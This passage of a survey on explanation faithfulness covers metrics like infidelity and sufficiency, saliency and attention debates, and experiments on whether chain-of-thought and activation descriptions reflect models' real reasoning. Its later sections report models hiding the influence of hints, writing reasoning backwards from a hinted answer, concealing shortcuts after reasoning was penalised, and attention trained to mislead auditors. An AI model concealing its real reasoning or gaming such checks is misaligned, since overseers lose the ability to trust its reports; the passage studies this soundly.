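With other models, the result depends on which changes the researcher makes. The two-pixel picture discussed under saliency maps had the score 3a + 5 × min(b, 1), with a = 0.2 and b = 2, and its saliency map was (3, 0). If the researcher changes one pixel at a time by a tiny amount, the map's infidelity is zero. If the researcher instead sets each pixel to zero in turn, the map correctly predicts a fall of 0.6 for a but predicts no fall for b, when the score actually falls by 5. The map's infidelity is then (0² + 5²) / 2 = 12.5, while the attributions (3, 2.5) have an infidelity of zero.

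Yeh and colleagues prove general versions of both results. Tiny changes to single features make the gradient the best explanation, while setting single features to zero favours the older method of covering one part of the input at a time. A third choice favours Shapley values, the quantities that SHAP estimates. An infidelity score is therefore much harder to interpret without a description of the changes used to compute it.

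### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for models that give rationales, defined two measures for a rationale R:

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone)

The score s is the probability that the model gives to the class it predicted for the whole text. High comprehensiveness is good because deleting the words that mattered should make the model less confident. Low sufficiency is good, despite the name, because the rationale alone should leave the model almost as confident as it was with the whole text. Comprehensiveness tests whether the prediction depends on the words in the rationale, while sufficiency tests whether those words are enough to produce it.

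For a model that adds up separate contributions, the two claims are equivalent. The table below applies both measures to the refused applicant, using the lender's score instead of a probability. The formula needs a value for every input, so "without" an input here means replacing its value with the average applicant's. The average applicant has one late payment, debts of five tenths and three years in the job, for a score of 2.

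| Reason given | Score without it | Comprehensiveness | Score with it alone | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two late payments | 5 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Debts of four tenths | 9 | −1 | 1 | 7 |
| One year in the job | 4 | 4 | 6 | 2 |

In every row, one measure is the contribution of the reason and the other is that of everything else. They therefore add up to 6, the gap between her score and the average applicant's, and have to rank the reasons in the same order.

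This stops working when features interact. Suppose a classifier gives a film review a 0.9 probability of being negative if it contains "Iran" or "disappointed", and 0.5 if it contains neither. For a review with both words, the rationale "disappointed" has an ideal sufficiency of 0.9 − 0.9 = 0. Its comprehensiveness is also 0, which is terrible, because the classifier still gives 0.9 when "disappointed" is removed and "Iran" remains. Suppose another classifier gives 0.9 only if the review contains both "not" and "funny", and 0.5 otherwise. For a review with both words, the rationale "not" has a comprehensiveness of 0.4, the best this classifier allows, but its sufficiency is also 0.4, the worst possible.

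### A model with four features

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, constructed a single case in which all three measures disagree. Their model has four features that are either on or off. The input to be explained has all of them on, and these are the scores that matter:

| Features on | Score |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 and 4 | 20 |
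| 2, 3 and 4 | 8 |
| 1, 3 and 4 | 17 |
| 1, 2 and 4 | 18 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 19 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 |
| 2 and 3 | 7 |
| 3 and 4 | 6 |
| 1 and 4 | 5 |

Switching off features 1 to 4 one at a time lowers the model's score by 12, 3, 2 and 1 respectively. Features 1 and 2 therefore look the most important, but the model scores only 1 when just those two are on.

Shanklin and colleagues compare three attributions: (12, 3, 2, 1), (2, 4, 3, 1) and (2, 1, 4, 3). For infidelity, they switch off one feature at a time. The first attribution matches the four drops exactly, so its infidelity is 0. The second gives

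[(2 − 12)² + (4 − 3)² + (3 − 2)² + (1 − 1)²] / 4 = 102 / 4 = 25.5

and the third gives (100 + 4 + 4 + 4) / 4 = 28.

The other two measures need a rationale, so Shanklin and colleagues take the two features with the highest attributions. For the first attribution, these are features 1 and 2. With only these features, the model scores 1, so sufficiency is 20 − 1 = 19. Without them, it has only features 3 and 4 and scores 6, so comprehensiveness is 20 − 6 = 14. The remaining entries are calculated in the same way.

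| Attribution | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each attribution is the best of the three on one measure. The first and third rows also mirror each other, because removing the third rationale leaves exactly the first. Removing the features that do worst alone therefore shows that features 3 and 4 were not enough either, so neither pair is enough without the other.

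The model is fairly ordinary. Switching a feature on never lowers the model's score, and dividing every score by 20 would turn the scores into probabilities without changing the rankings. But Shanklin and colleagues built the model to produce the disagreement, so it proves only that such cases exist.

In *ERASER*, DeYoung and colleagues scored attention weights, gradients, LIME and random attributions on seven datasets of real text, averaging over rationales of several lengths. On every dataset, the same method scored best on both comprehensiveness and sufficiency (LIME on six, gradients on the other). The rankings agreed less below first place. On five datasets, gradients beat attention on comprehensiveness but lost on sufficiency in four cases and tied in the other. For film reviews, gradients scored 0.142 and attention 0.129 on comprehensiveness, and 0.112 and 0.097 on sufficiency, where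 lower is better, so small differences could explain the reversals.

### Three choices inside every measure

Shanklin and colleagues argue that the measures differ in three choices. Someone has to decide which altered inputs to compare with the original, what response from the model counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. In symbols,

faithfulness = combine over all comparisons [judge(s(x), s(x′))]

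where x′ is an altered input, and the explanation affects the choice of x′, the judging rule or both. They rewrite eight published measures in this form and check that each rewritten version ranks explanations exactly as the original does. They reverse the sign where necessary so that higher is always better.

| Measure | Altered input x′ | What counts in favour | Combined by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | x − I, for chosen changes I | −(s(x) − s(x′) − φ · I)² | Mean |
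| Faithfulness correlation | Random sets of features, all the same size, set to baseline values | Drops s(x) − s(x′) that rise and fall with the set's total attribution | Correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | Rationale removed | s(x) − s(x′) | One comparison |
| Area over the perturbation curve | Top-ranked features replaced, for several numbers of features | s(x) − s(x′) | Mean |
| Prediction gap on important features | Noise added to the top-ranked features | Size of the change, up or down | Mean |
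| Sufficiency | Only the rationale kept | s(x′) − s(x) | One comparison |
| Insertion score | Top-ranked pixels restored to a blurred picture | s(x′) | Mean |
| Prediction gap on unimportant features | Noise added to all other features | Minus the size of the change | Mean |

In this table, replacing the applicant's debt with the average raises her score from 8 to 9. Comprehensiveness therefore gives "your debts" a value of −1, which makes it a bad reason for the refusal. A measure that counts changes in either direction would give it a value of 1, even though her debts counted in her favour.

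The scheme covers feature attributions and rationales for single outputs, but not free-text explanations or chains of thought. Shanklin and colleagues leave open whether it extends to statements about what would have changed a decision. Because every comparison uses only the outputs of one fixed model, the scheme also leaves out measures that retrain the model or examine its internals.

### An incomplete requirement

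Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is a single, incompletely specified requirement. Everyone whose measure they rewrote agrees that an explanation should be accurate about the model. But only a definite claim can be judged for accuracy, and a list of highlighted words does not contain one. Highlighting "disappointed" might mean that the word was necessary for the model's output, or that it would have been enough on its own. A list of numbers might predict changes in the model's score, or only rank the features.

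This is a convincing account of the film reviews. Both calculations are correct, so the disagreement disappears once someone specifies what highlighting the word means. The account also suggests a way to avoid the problem, which is to write explanations as explicit claims. For example, "With no late payments, you would have got the loan" leaves much less to interpret than "late payments: +6".

On this view, anyone who chooses a measure has to justify it by what the explanation is for. A developer who plans to stop a classifier relying on the word "Iran" needs to know what the output depends on, so sufficiency alone would be a poor guide. Sufficiency would be more useful to someone checking whether a short extract can replace a long document. Shanklin and colleagues try to justify their choice this way for the notices that US lenders send to refused applicants.

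The measures might also disagree because they are imperfect attempts to measure the same thing, or because people have different concepts of faithfulness.

### Measurement error and deleted words

Measurement error in the ordinary sense can't explain the disagreement in the four-feature example, because nobody sampled or estimated anything. Shanklin and colleagues make this point more generally. Their scheme reproduces each measure exactly, so the measures must define different quantities.

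That argument doesn't quite work, because sufficiency and comprehensiveness might both be rough measures of what a model relied on, just as two exams with different, exactly defined scores can both be rough measures of mathematical ability. A better reply is that nobody has defined "relied on" in a way that would let us tell which measure is less accurate. When either of two words would have produced the same answer, it isn't clear that there is any further fact about which one the model relied on, at least as far as its outputs go.

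In practice, though, some of the disagreement is clearly error. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), Tomsett and colleagues found that several popular measures correlated only weakly with each other, and that some depended heavily on settings their inventors had not documented. The paper recommends reporting several measures along with their disagreements.

Deleting features is a well-known source of error. A review with its most important words cut out may be unlike anything in the training data, so the model's confidence might fall because the text is broken rather than because evidence is missing. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) examines this for explanations scored by sufficiency and comprehensiveness. *GInX-Eval* (2023) gives an example in which a network classifies molecules as toxic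 or harmless and the explanation is a fragment of the molecule. In the network's internal representation, the fragments that explained a toxic molecule lay closer to the harmless molecules. The network may then label the fragment harmless, and the explanation will fail a sufficiency test even if it picked out the part that made the molecule toxic.

Developers could also exploit such inputs. A classifier could behave normally on complete reviews but predict with high confidence when given only a few words, and with low confidence when a longer text has gaps. Almost any short rationale would score well on both sufficiency and comprehensiveness, and users who only submit complete reviews would notice nothing. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) presents methods for inflating deletion-based scores and shows how large the increase can be.

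Researchers have made the altered inputs more familiar in several ways. Some also delete the features from the training data and retrain the model, some add randomly masked texts to the training data from the start, and others train a separate model on masked texts to do the evaluating. But the retrained model or the separate evaluator is not the model that somebody wanted to explain. Training on masked texts from the start avoids this objection only if the developer then deploys that model.

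A less demanding precaution is to compare each explanation with a random one, as *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings* (2022) recommends for texts from outside the training domain. The random explanation also leaves the model with broken text, so at least part of the resulting error should cancel out. DeYoung and colleagues had already reported random scores. On the sentence pairs that Camburu and colleagues annotated with explanations, attention-based rationales had a sufficiency of 0.583, worse than the 0.487 for random words.

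It may not cancel completely, because methods can differ in how much of the input they remove. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) argues that this can unfairly penalise some methods, and adjusts the scores for the amount of information lost.

### Rival concepts and causal abstraction

Shanklin and colleagues reject the idea of rival concepts because all eight measures assess faithfulness by how the model's output responds to altered inputs. But they had restricted the scheme to measures of that kind, so the agreement is partly a result of the selection, and they limit their conclusion accordingly. Outside those limits, some researchers hold that matching the model's outputs is not enough. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025), for example, requires a faithful interpretation to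 reflect the internal decision process too.

In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) turn that requirement into a definition. The explanation is a simple algorithm with named intermediate steps. To test it, researchers specify which parts of the network carry out each step, then change those parts and check whether the network behaves as the algorithm predicts.

One example is a task with four shapes, grouped into two pairs. The answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The proposed algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then compares the two results. The hypothesis is that a small network stores the result for the first pair in four particular neurons.

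For the input triangle, triangle, triangle, square, the first pair matches and the second does not, so the answer is "false". A researcher then runs the network on a different input, square, triangle, triangle, triangle, where the first pair does not match, and copies the values of the four neurons from this second run into the first. If the network follows the algorithm, it should now compute the answer for two pairs that don't match, so its output should change to "true".

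Geiger and colleagues call this an interchange intervention, and they score an explanation by repeating it:

interchange intervention accuracy = swaps where network and algorithm give the same output / all swaps

There are 3⁴ = 81 possible inputs, so for each intermediate step there are 81² = 6,561 ways to combine an original input with a second one. This network's weights were set by hand to follow the algorithm, and it passed every test. When a network passes 100% of the tests, the algorithm is an exact abstraction of it. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains that lower percentages show how closely the algorithm approximates an exact abstraction.

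A network that had simply memorised the 81 answers would produce the same outputs, so no test based on inputs and outputs could tell it apart from the first. It would have no reason to store whether the first pair matched, though, and the swaps should expose this. Geiger and colleagues make the same objection to the fidelity score used with LIME, which is the average difference between two models' outputs on inputs near the one being explained:

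LIME fidelity = average of distance(network's output, simple model's output)

LIME gives identical explanations for two networks with identical outputs, even if the networks work differently inside. Geiger and colleagues therefore argue that such an explanation reveals nothing meaningful about the steps between input and output.

So there do seem to be rival concepts of faithfulness. An explanation that fits both the memorising network and the one that compares pairs is acceptable if faithfulness concerns only behaviour, but not if it concerns the internal process. Testing altered inputs can't settle which concept is right, because the two networks give the same output for every input. The behavioural concept is probably enough for a refused applicant who wants to know what to change, but a researcher who wants to know how the network works needs the internal one.

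Measures that look inside the network also require choices. Geiger and colleagues say that the right measure depends on the situation, and list three things that can vary: how to compare the states of the network and the algorithm, which interventions to try, and how to summarise the results. For instance, if an explanation has to be perfect on certain inputs for safety reasons, an average over all inputs would be the wrong summary. These three choices nearly match those in Shanklin's scheme. The idea of an incomplete requirement therefore seems to apply within each concept, though it cannot explain the difference between the concepts.

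Causal abstraction also requires researchers to choose how to match the algorithm's steps to the network. In a trained network, a step's result may be spread over many neurons, much as Bau's random mixtures spread "dog" and "car" over two units. Geiger and colleagues let researchers search for a rotation that separates the results again, and report finding one for a network that had learned the task with the shapes.

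Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that any network can be matched to any algorithm if the matching can be as complicated as one likes, under assumptions they consider reasonable. Passing the test is then no evidence that an explanation is faithful. In the example, if the neurons still hold the four original shapes, a complicated enough rule for reading them could itself compute whether the first pair matches, and the researcher would wrongly credit the network with that step. Most researchers avoid this by allowing only linear rules, such as rotations. This assumes that networks store information in a form that linear rules can read, and if some network doesn't, a faithful explanation of it could fail the test.

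## Experiments testing whether explanations match the model

Researchers test an explanation by changing something and checking whether the result agrees with the explanation. Suppose a loan officer says that a lender's neural network refused an applicant because of her debts. This implies that the network would have granted the loan without them. If the lender reruns the application with no debts and the network still refuses, the explanation is wrong for this applicant. If the network grants the loan, the explanation may be right, but a different one may also fit the result. For instance, the network might count debts only against people who rent, which a single rerun would not reveal.

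A failed test is therefore stronger evidence than a passed one, provided that a faithful explanation would have passed. Several disputes over experiments are about whether it would have.

### Randomised networks and saliency maps

By 2018 researchers had many ways of making a saliency map, and often chose between them by looking at the maps. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether the maps depended on what a network had learned. They took Inception v3, a network trained to recognise objects in photographs, and replaced its weights with random numbers in 17 steps, from the output back to the first layers. At each step they compared the new map with the original.

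A second test used a network trained on pictures with shuffled labels, so that a handwritten 3 might be labelled an 8. The network was trained until it had memorised more than 95% of these labels, but it could only guess on new pictures. A map that shows what a network has learned about digits should look different for this network than for one trained on the true labels.

| Method | How it makes the map | Effect of randomising | Result |
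|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Rate at which the score changes with each pixel | Map changes substantially | Pass |
| GradCAM | Gradients at the last convolutional layer, shown as coarse regions | Map changes | Pass |
| Guided backpropagation | Gradient, with negative values set to zero on the way back | Almost none with random weights; still marks most of the digit with shuffled labels | Fail |
| Guided GradCAM | The two previous maps multiplied together | Almost none with random weights | Fail |
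| Integrated gradients | Gradients added up between a blank picture and the real one, times the input | Outline stays, but plus and minus signs change | Mixed |

The result was mixed because integrated gradients multiplies by the pixel values, and in a picture of a white digit on black the background pixels are zero. Zero times a random number is still zero, so the outline of the digit survives however bad the network is. Someone looking at the map would see a 3 and might conclude that the network had recognised one. Adebayo and colleagues also tried an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained model, and its pictures looked strikingly similar to those of guided backpropagation.

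This was a good reason to stop judging saliency maps by eye, but it is less clear that it was a good reason to stop using guided backpropagation. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, pointed out that the test pictures usually contained a single object in the middle. An untrained network may respond to that object because there is nothing else to respond to. If so, even a sound method should give similar maps before and after training.

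Yona and Greenfeld built tasks without this problem. In one, each input combined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the correct label. Guided backpropagation marked just the espresso for the trained network but both photographs for one with random weights. So the method depends on the weights, and the earlier conclusion was too strong. But they support this with example pictures, the kind of evidence that Adebayo and colleagues had warned against.

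Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found another reason why a faithful map might fail the test. Randomising from the output down leaves the early layers intact for most of the test. If those layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the later layers can't either, so a faithful map should leave the lake dark both before and after randomisation. Some networks also have connections that skip over layers. Randomising one layer of such a network barely changed its scores, so a map that barely changed was correct.

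Binder and colleagues also found that a method can pass the test by producing random noise. Scores are higher the more two maps differ, and two maps of pure noise differ about as much as maps can. When they instead blurred parts of each picture and measured the effect on the network's output, guided backpropagation did substantially better than the plain gradient, the reverse of their ranking in the randomisation test.

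Passing a test can be weak evidence that a method is faithful. Suppose that half of all proposed methods are faithful, that every faithful method passes, and that 80% of the unfaithful ones pass too. A pass then raises the probability that a method is faithful from 50% to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.4), or about 56%. A fail would lower it to zero, but only if every faithful method passes, which Binder and colleagues give good reason to doubt.

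Passing a randomisation test is still sometimes treated as evidence that an explanation matches the model. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), a paper on image classification, found that its maps changed a lot when the model's weights were randomised, and takes this to suggest that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees". The change shows only that the maps depend on the weights in some way.

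### Attention weights

Natural language processing researchers had a similar argument about attention weights. Many papers displayed the weights as a heat map and treated the brightest words as the reason for the output. If such a heat map is faithful to the model, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and very different weights should give a different prediction. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested both conditions.

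Their main models were recurrent networks that read a text in both directions before applying attention. For the first test, they ranked the words in each text by attention, by gradient and by how much the output changed when they deleted the word. They compared the rankings using a correlation that is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. On film reviews, attention had an average correlation of 0.37 with gradients and about 0.30 with deletion. On messages about hockey or baseball, its correlation with gradients was only about 0.1. Gradients and deletion agreed with each other considerably better on nearly every dataset.

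In the second test, Jain and Wallace kept the trained network fixed and replaced its attention weights. In one negative film review, the original weights emphasised the word "waste". They found other weights that emphasised "was", and the network's output was still 0.01, a confident "negative". Even randomly shuffling the weights typically changed the output by only 0.006. They found such alternative weights for a large share of texts, but much less often for the records of patients whom the network classified as diabetic, where a few words probably determine the output.

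Suppose a text has three positions whose features are worth 2, 2 and 0 towards "negative". Attention weights of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 give a total of 0.9 × 2 + 0.05 × 2 = 1.9, and swapping the first two weights gives the same total. A recurrent network passes information along the text, so the position of "was" may already contain what the network took from "waste". High attention to a position therefore does not necessarily mean that the network relied on the word there. Jain and Wallace's results fit this explanation, because attention agreed much better with gradients (0.65 on film reviews) in a simpler model that processed each word separately.

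Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlations but objected to the replacement test. Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for every text, without asking whether any trained network would produce them. An average film review has 179 words, so they could adjust 179 weights while keeping a single output constant, and it is hardly surprising that they found a solution. *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019) makes the same objection and adds that nobody would rely on weights the model does not produce.

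Wiegreffe and Pinter trained complete networks to imitate the original's predictions while attending to different words. They succeeded, and concluded that their alternative attention weights were less extreme than Jain and Wallace's. But the weights in one of their networks for film reviews differed from the original's by an average of 0.615, where the largest possible difference is 0.69. That network classified the reviews as well as the original did, scoring 0.905 against 0.902.

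They then gave each set of weights to a simpler network that processed every word in isolation. On film reviews, this network scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights, and 0.700 with the alternative weights just described. On one medical dataset, the alternative weights did as well as the original ones. Wiegreffe and Pinter take this as evidence that ordinary training produces meaningful attention weights. That seems right, but the weights here identify words that are informative about the label, and the original network could still have based a given prediction on other words.

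| Question | Where the two papers stand | Kind of dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Does attention agree with gradients and deletion? | Both accept that it does so only weakly | None |
| Can a trained network attend to other words and predict the same? | Both accept that it sometimes can, but differ on how easily | Fact |
| Do weights count if no network produces them? | Jain and Wallace use them; Wiegreffe and Pinter do not | What the test should be |
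| Must an explanation be the only one? | Jain and Wallace expect it to be; Wiegreffe and Pinter call attention "an" explanation, not "the" explanation | Word |

The last row accounts for the papers' conflicting titles. Wiegreffe and Pinter note that if an explanation only has to be plausible, finding a second one doesn't count against the first, and the right experiment would be to ask people. If it has to be faithful, they agree that Jain and Wallace's requirement makes sense. Under that meaning, a smaller disagreement remains about how often one set of attention weights can be swapped for another in trained networks.

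Later work suggests that the answer varies with the task. *Learning to Deceive* trained models to steer attention away from words they were not supposed to use, so that their real weights could mislead an auditor. But when *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) applied Wiegreffe and Pinter's training method to question answering and to sentence pairs, the method failed to produce clearly different weights. All these experiments used networks with one layer of attention, so their numbers don't carry over directly to current language models, which have many layers.

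### Hints and written reasoning

A chain of thought looks much more like an explanation than a heat map does, and researchers often use it as one. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify 1,000 papers on chain of thought from 2024 and 2025. It classified 217 of them as relying on the chain of thought as an account of the model's internal computation, for example by using it to diagnose errors.

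Researchers usually test whether an explanation matches the model by planting an influence in the prompt and checking whether the model mentions it. Turpin and colleagues (2023) established this method in an experiment described by Barez and colleagues. Turpin's group reordered the multiple-choice options in the prompt's example questions so that the correct one always had the same letter, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose B for the new question too. When B was wrong, accuracy fell by as much as 36%, and the models wrote detailed reasoning for the wrong answer without ever mentioning the pattern.

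Both models are long obsolete, and neither had been trained specifically to reason at length. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) applied the same idea to two models that had, adding hints to exam questions, such as a statement that the answer is C. When a hint influenced its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Ordinary models would apparently have done worse, since *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mention such cues significantly more often.

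It is easy to misread these percentages. *CRoS* (2026) explains the calculation for its own version of the test, which uses hints towards wrong answers and only questions that the model gets right without them:

acknowledgement rate = switches to the hinted answer that the reasoning attributes to the hint / all switches to the hinted answer

Suppose a model answers 500 questions correctly, and hints make it change its answer on 80 of them. If it mentions the hint in 20 of those 80 cases, its rate is 25%. The other 420 questions do not count. Suppose a second model changes its answer on ten questions and mentions the hint twice, for a rate of 20%. The second model scores lower, even though it changed its answer without mentioning the hint 8 times, compared with 60 times for the first.

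*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) is the largest of these comparisons, covering 12 openly available reasoning models, 498 questions and six kinds of hint. Among the 10,276 answers that a hint had changed, the rate of acknowledging the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Training method and model family predicted this rate better than model size did.

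The study also tested DeepSeek-R1, which acknowledged 74.8% of the hints, compared with 39% earlier. Grading may explain part of this gap of nearly 36 percentage points. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same answers gave overall rates up to 12.9 points apart, which is much less than the gap. Until someone explains the rest, a single acknowledgement rate should not be treated as a fixed property of a model.

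The result also depends on whether researchers check the reasoning or the answer. By a keyword count, the models mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of their reasoning but in only 28.6% of the answers they then gave the user. Young infers that the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it. That may be so, but an answer is usually shorter than the reasoning and leaves most things out, and a keyword shows only that a text mentions the hint, not that it admits to following it. Young also cites an odder result from Cornish and Rogers, who found that on logic puzzles DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

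When a planted hint changes the answer and the reasoning does not mention it, the reasoning has left out a cause. The written steps may still have contributed to the answer. A student who looks up an answer at the back of the book may then find a good proof, which leaves out the peek but still records how she reached the result. Something similar could be happening in the cases collected in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026), where a model was wrong by itself but right when the user tentatively suggested the correct answer. Barez and colleagues mention Zaman and Srivastava's warning that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness, but still consider any notable amount of it dangerous.

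A good score on planted hints also has limits, because such hints are unusually obvious influences. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) cites a training method by Hase and Potts that improved results by 35 percentage points on hints but by only two on ordinary benchmark questions. A model may therefore learn to report hints without becoming much better at reporting other influences on its answers.

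### Changes to the reasoning and traces inside the model

Other experiments change the reasoning instead of the question. Young reports that Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut chains of thought short, reworded them and inserted mistakes, and found that the effect on the final answer varied a great deal from task to task. If a model gives the same answer when its reasoning stops after the first line, it did not need the remaining lines. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) treats whether a wrong step constrains what the model writes next as a separate question, and tests it by inserting errors and letting the model continue. As its title suggests, how much the reasoning matters depends on the difficulty of the task.

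That fits other recent findings. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites work showing that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer. It also cites Boppana and colleagues (2026), who describe some reasoning as "performative" because the model keeps writing long after it has settled on an answer. A model's chain of thought might therefore be worth less as an explanation on an easy question than on a hard one.

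Inserted errors are harder to interpret than deletions. If the answer survives a false step, the model may not have used its written reasoning, or it may have detected and corrected the error, which is desirable. Barez and colleagues give an example that arose without tampering. A model calculates the hypotenuse of a right-angled triangle as 16, then adds the correct length, 13, to the other two sides without mentioning the change. Following the written steps literally would give a different answer from the model's, so the text must omit something. However, the omission is small, and the other steps may be accurate.

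Tests that use hints or edited reasoning observe only a model's inputs and outputs, whereas Anthropic's 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku examined the model's internal computation. The model gave a false account of how it had added 36 and 59, which Barez and colleagues count as a failure of chain of thought. It is more precisely a failure of self-description, because the model gave the account when asked about a sum it had already done, rather than writing it out to reach the answer.

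Another case from that research is better evidence about reasoning. The prompt contained a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote out a calculation in which a cosine came to 0.8, which led to 4. The trace showed that the model had worked backwards from the hint, choosing 0.8 because it would give 4. This is stronger evidence than a failure to mention a hint, because it shows that the model wrote its steps in the reverse of their real order. The researchers had to trace this prompt individually, however, so we can't infer from this case how often models do this.

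Training can also weaken the link between what a model does and what it writes. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google described a run in which its training accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone monitoring only the reasoning would have seen a large improvement, but the fall did not mean the model was taking fewer shortcuts. Google cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning.

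The Anthropic hint study had produced a related result without any penalty on the text. According to Young, models rewarded in training for exploiting hints learned to exploit them but mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. A model's chain of thought may therefore pass a faithfulness test before further training and fail it afterwards, so a developer would have to repeat the test.

### Descriptions of internal states

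If a model's own words are unreliable, another model might describe its internal state instead. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced a technique for this, which Šekrst and Geld criticise. Anthropic announced the technique in *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), subtitled "Turning Claude's thoughts into text".

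The states rebuilt from the English descriptions captured about 60% to 80% of the variation in the originals. A description could score well and still be wrong. Šekrst and Geld imagine one that reads roughly "this state responds to words like 'sorry', and it is the model deciding to soften bad news". If the first half is enough to rebuild the state, the second half could be false and the score would hardly change.

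An experiment by the developers partly supports them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted individual claims from the descriptions and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims worsened it most, but deleting a false claim about a related subject worsened it more than deleting an unrelated false claim, so a false claim that is nearly right helps to reconstruct the state. The rate of invented details also stayed level during training, though we would expect it to fall if training penalized false claims. The trends were noisy, and the experiment covered only claims about the text the model was reading, which are much easier to check than claims about what the model was doing with it.

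In addition to reconstruction, the developers tested whether editing a description would change the model's output. When the model was about to write the second line of a rhyming couplet, the description of its state mentioned a plan to end on "rabbit". They changed this to "mouse", rebuilt a state from each version of the description, and added the difference between the two to the model's real state. The model then ended the line on "mouse" about half the time. It could have kept "rabbit", so the result is fairly good evidence that the state helps to choose the rhyme.

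Šekrst and Geld accept such results but think they don't fully support the descriptions. The developers also report that some models internally represent that they are being tested, even when they never write this. Making the prompts more realistic changed the descriptions in the expected direction. But a state that represented only that a prompt looked artificial would have changed in the same way, so the experiment cannot distinguish a belief about being tested from a reaction to odd formatting.

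Karvonen and colleagues, several of them at Anthropic, asked whether such descriptions help anyone predict what a model will do. They took strange behaviour from real conversations and edited the prompts to find its causes. In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a short function, randomNum(max, min), which multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second. For the inputs 10 and 2, the result lies between 2 and 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b", it made the mistake only once in 30, so the names "max" and "min" were evidently the cause.

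They collected many such edits, some that changed a behaviour by at least 50 percentage points and some that changed it by 15 or less. Another language model then read the conversation and predicted which edits would have a large effect. It made these predictions with and without help from natural language autoencoders and two other tools that read internal states, and none of the three improved them. This held for both models under study and for all three models used as the predictor.

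The tools changed individual predictions, but they misled the predictor often enough to cancel the benefit. Their outputs usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. When an edit changed the behaviour, the autoencoder's text stated the cause in only 0.6% of cases. Šekrst and Geld's argument would predict roughly this pattern, in which descriptions name what is present in a state but leave out what it does.

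The descriptions may still be true, because even a true description doesn't improve these predictions if the predictor could have worked out the same thing from the conversation. Karvonen and colleagues also allowed the tools only to read internal states, not change them, because changing them would have come close to running the experiment whose result the predictor had to guess. The same kinds of tool have clearly helped to find hidden behaviour that researchers had planted in a model, such as a secret word. A planted word stands out because it appears nowhere in the prompt, whereas the cause of Gemma's mistake was visible in the prompt.

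Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to predict how edits would affect their own behaviour, and the models improved considerably. To test whether a model has special access to its own workings, they trained two models, each on data about itself and the other. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. The models had evidently learned from the behavioural data, as an outside observer would, and showed no sign of anything like introspection. Earlier studies with hints had given mixed results on this point.

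Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the descriptions to suggest hypotheses and then checking these by other means. Šekrst and Geld reply that this advice is hardest to follow where people most want the tool. For example, people who suspect a model of hiding its aims have no independent record of those aims to check against. Karvonen and colleagues accept that their test covers only causes that researchers can check by editing a prompt, but they still regard failure on these as a bad sign for cases that nobody can check.

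## Experiments on how people respond to explanations and justifications

In experiments on people, researchers show participants a model's output, vary the explanation or justification that comes with it, and record what the participants decide or how they feel about it.

### Justifications for auditors and investors

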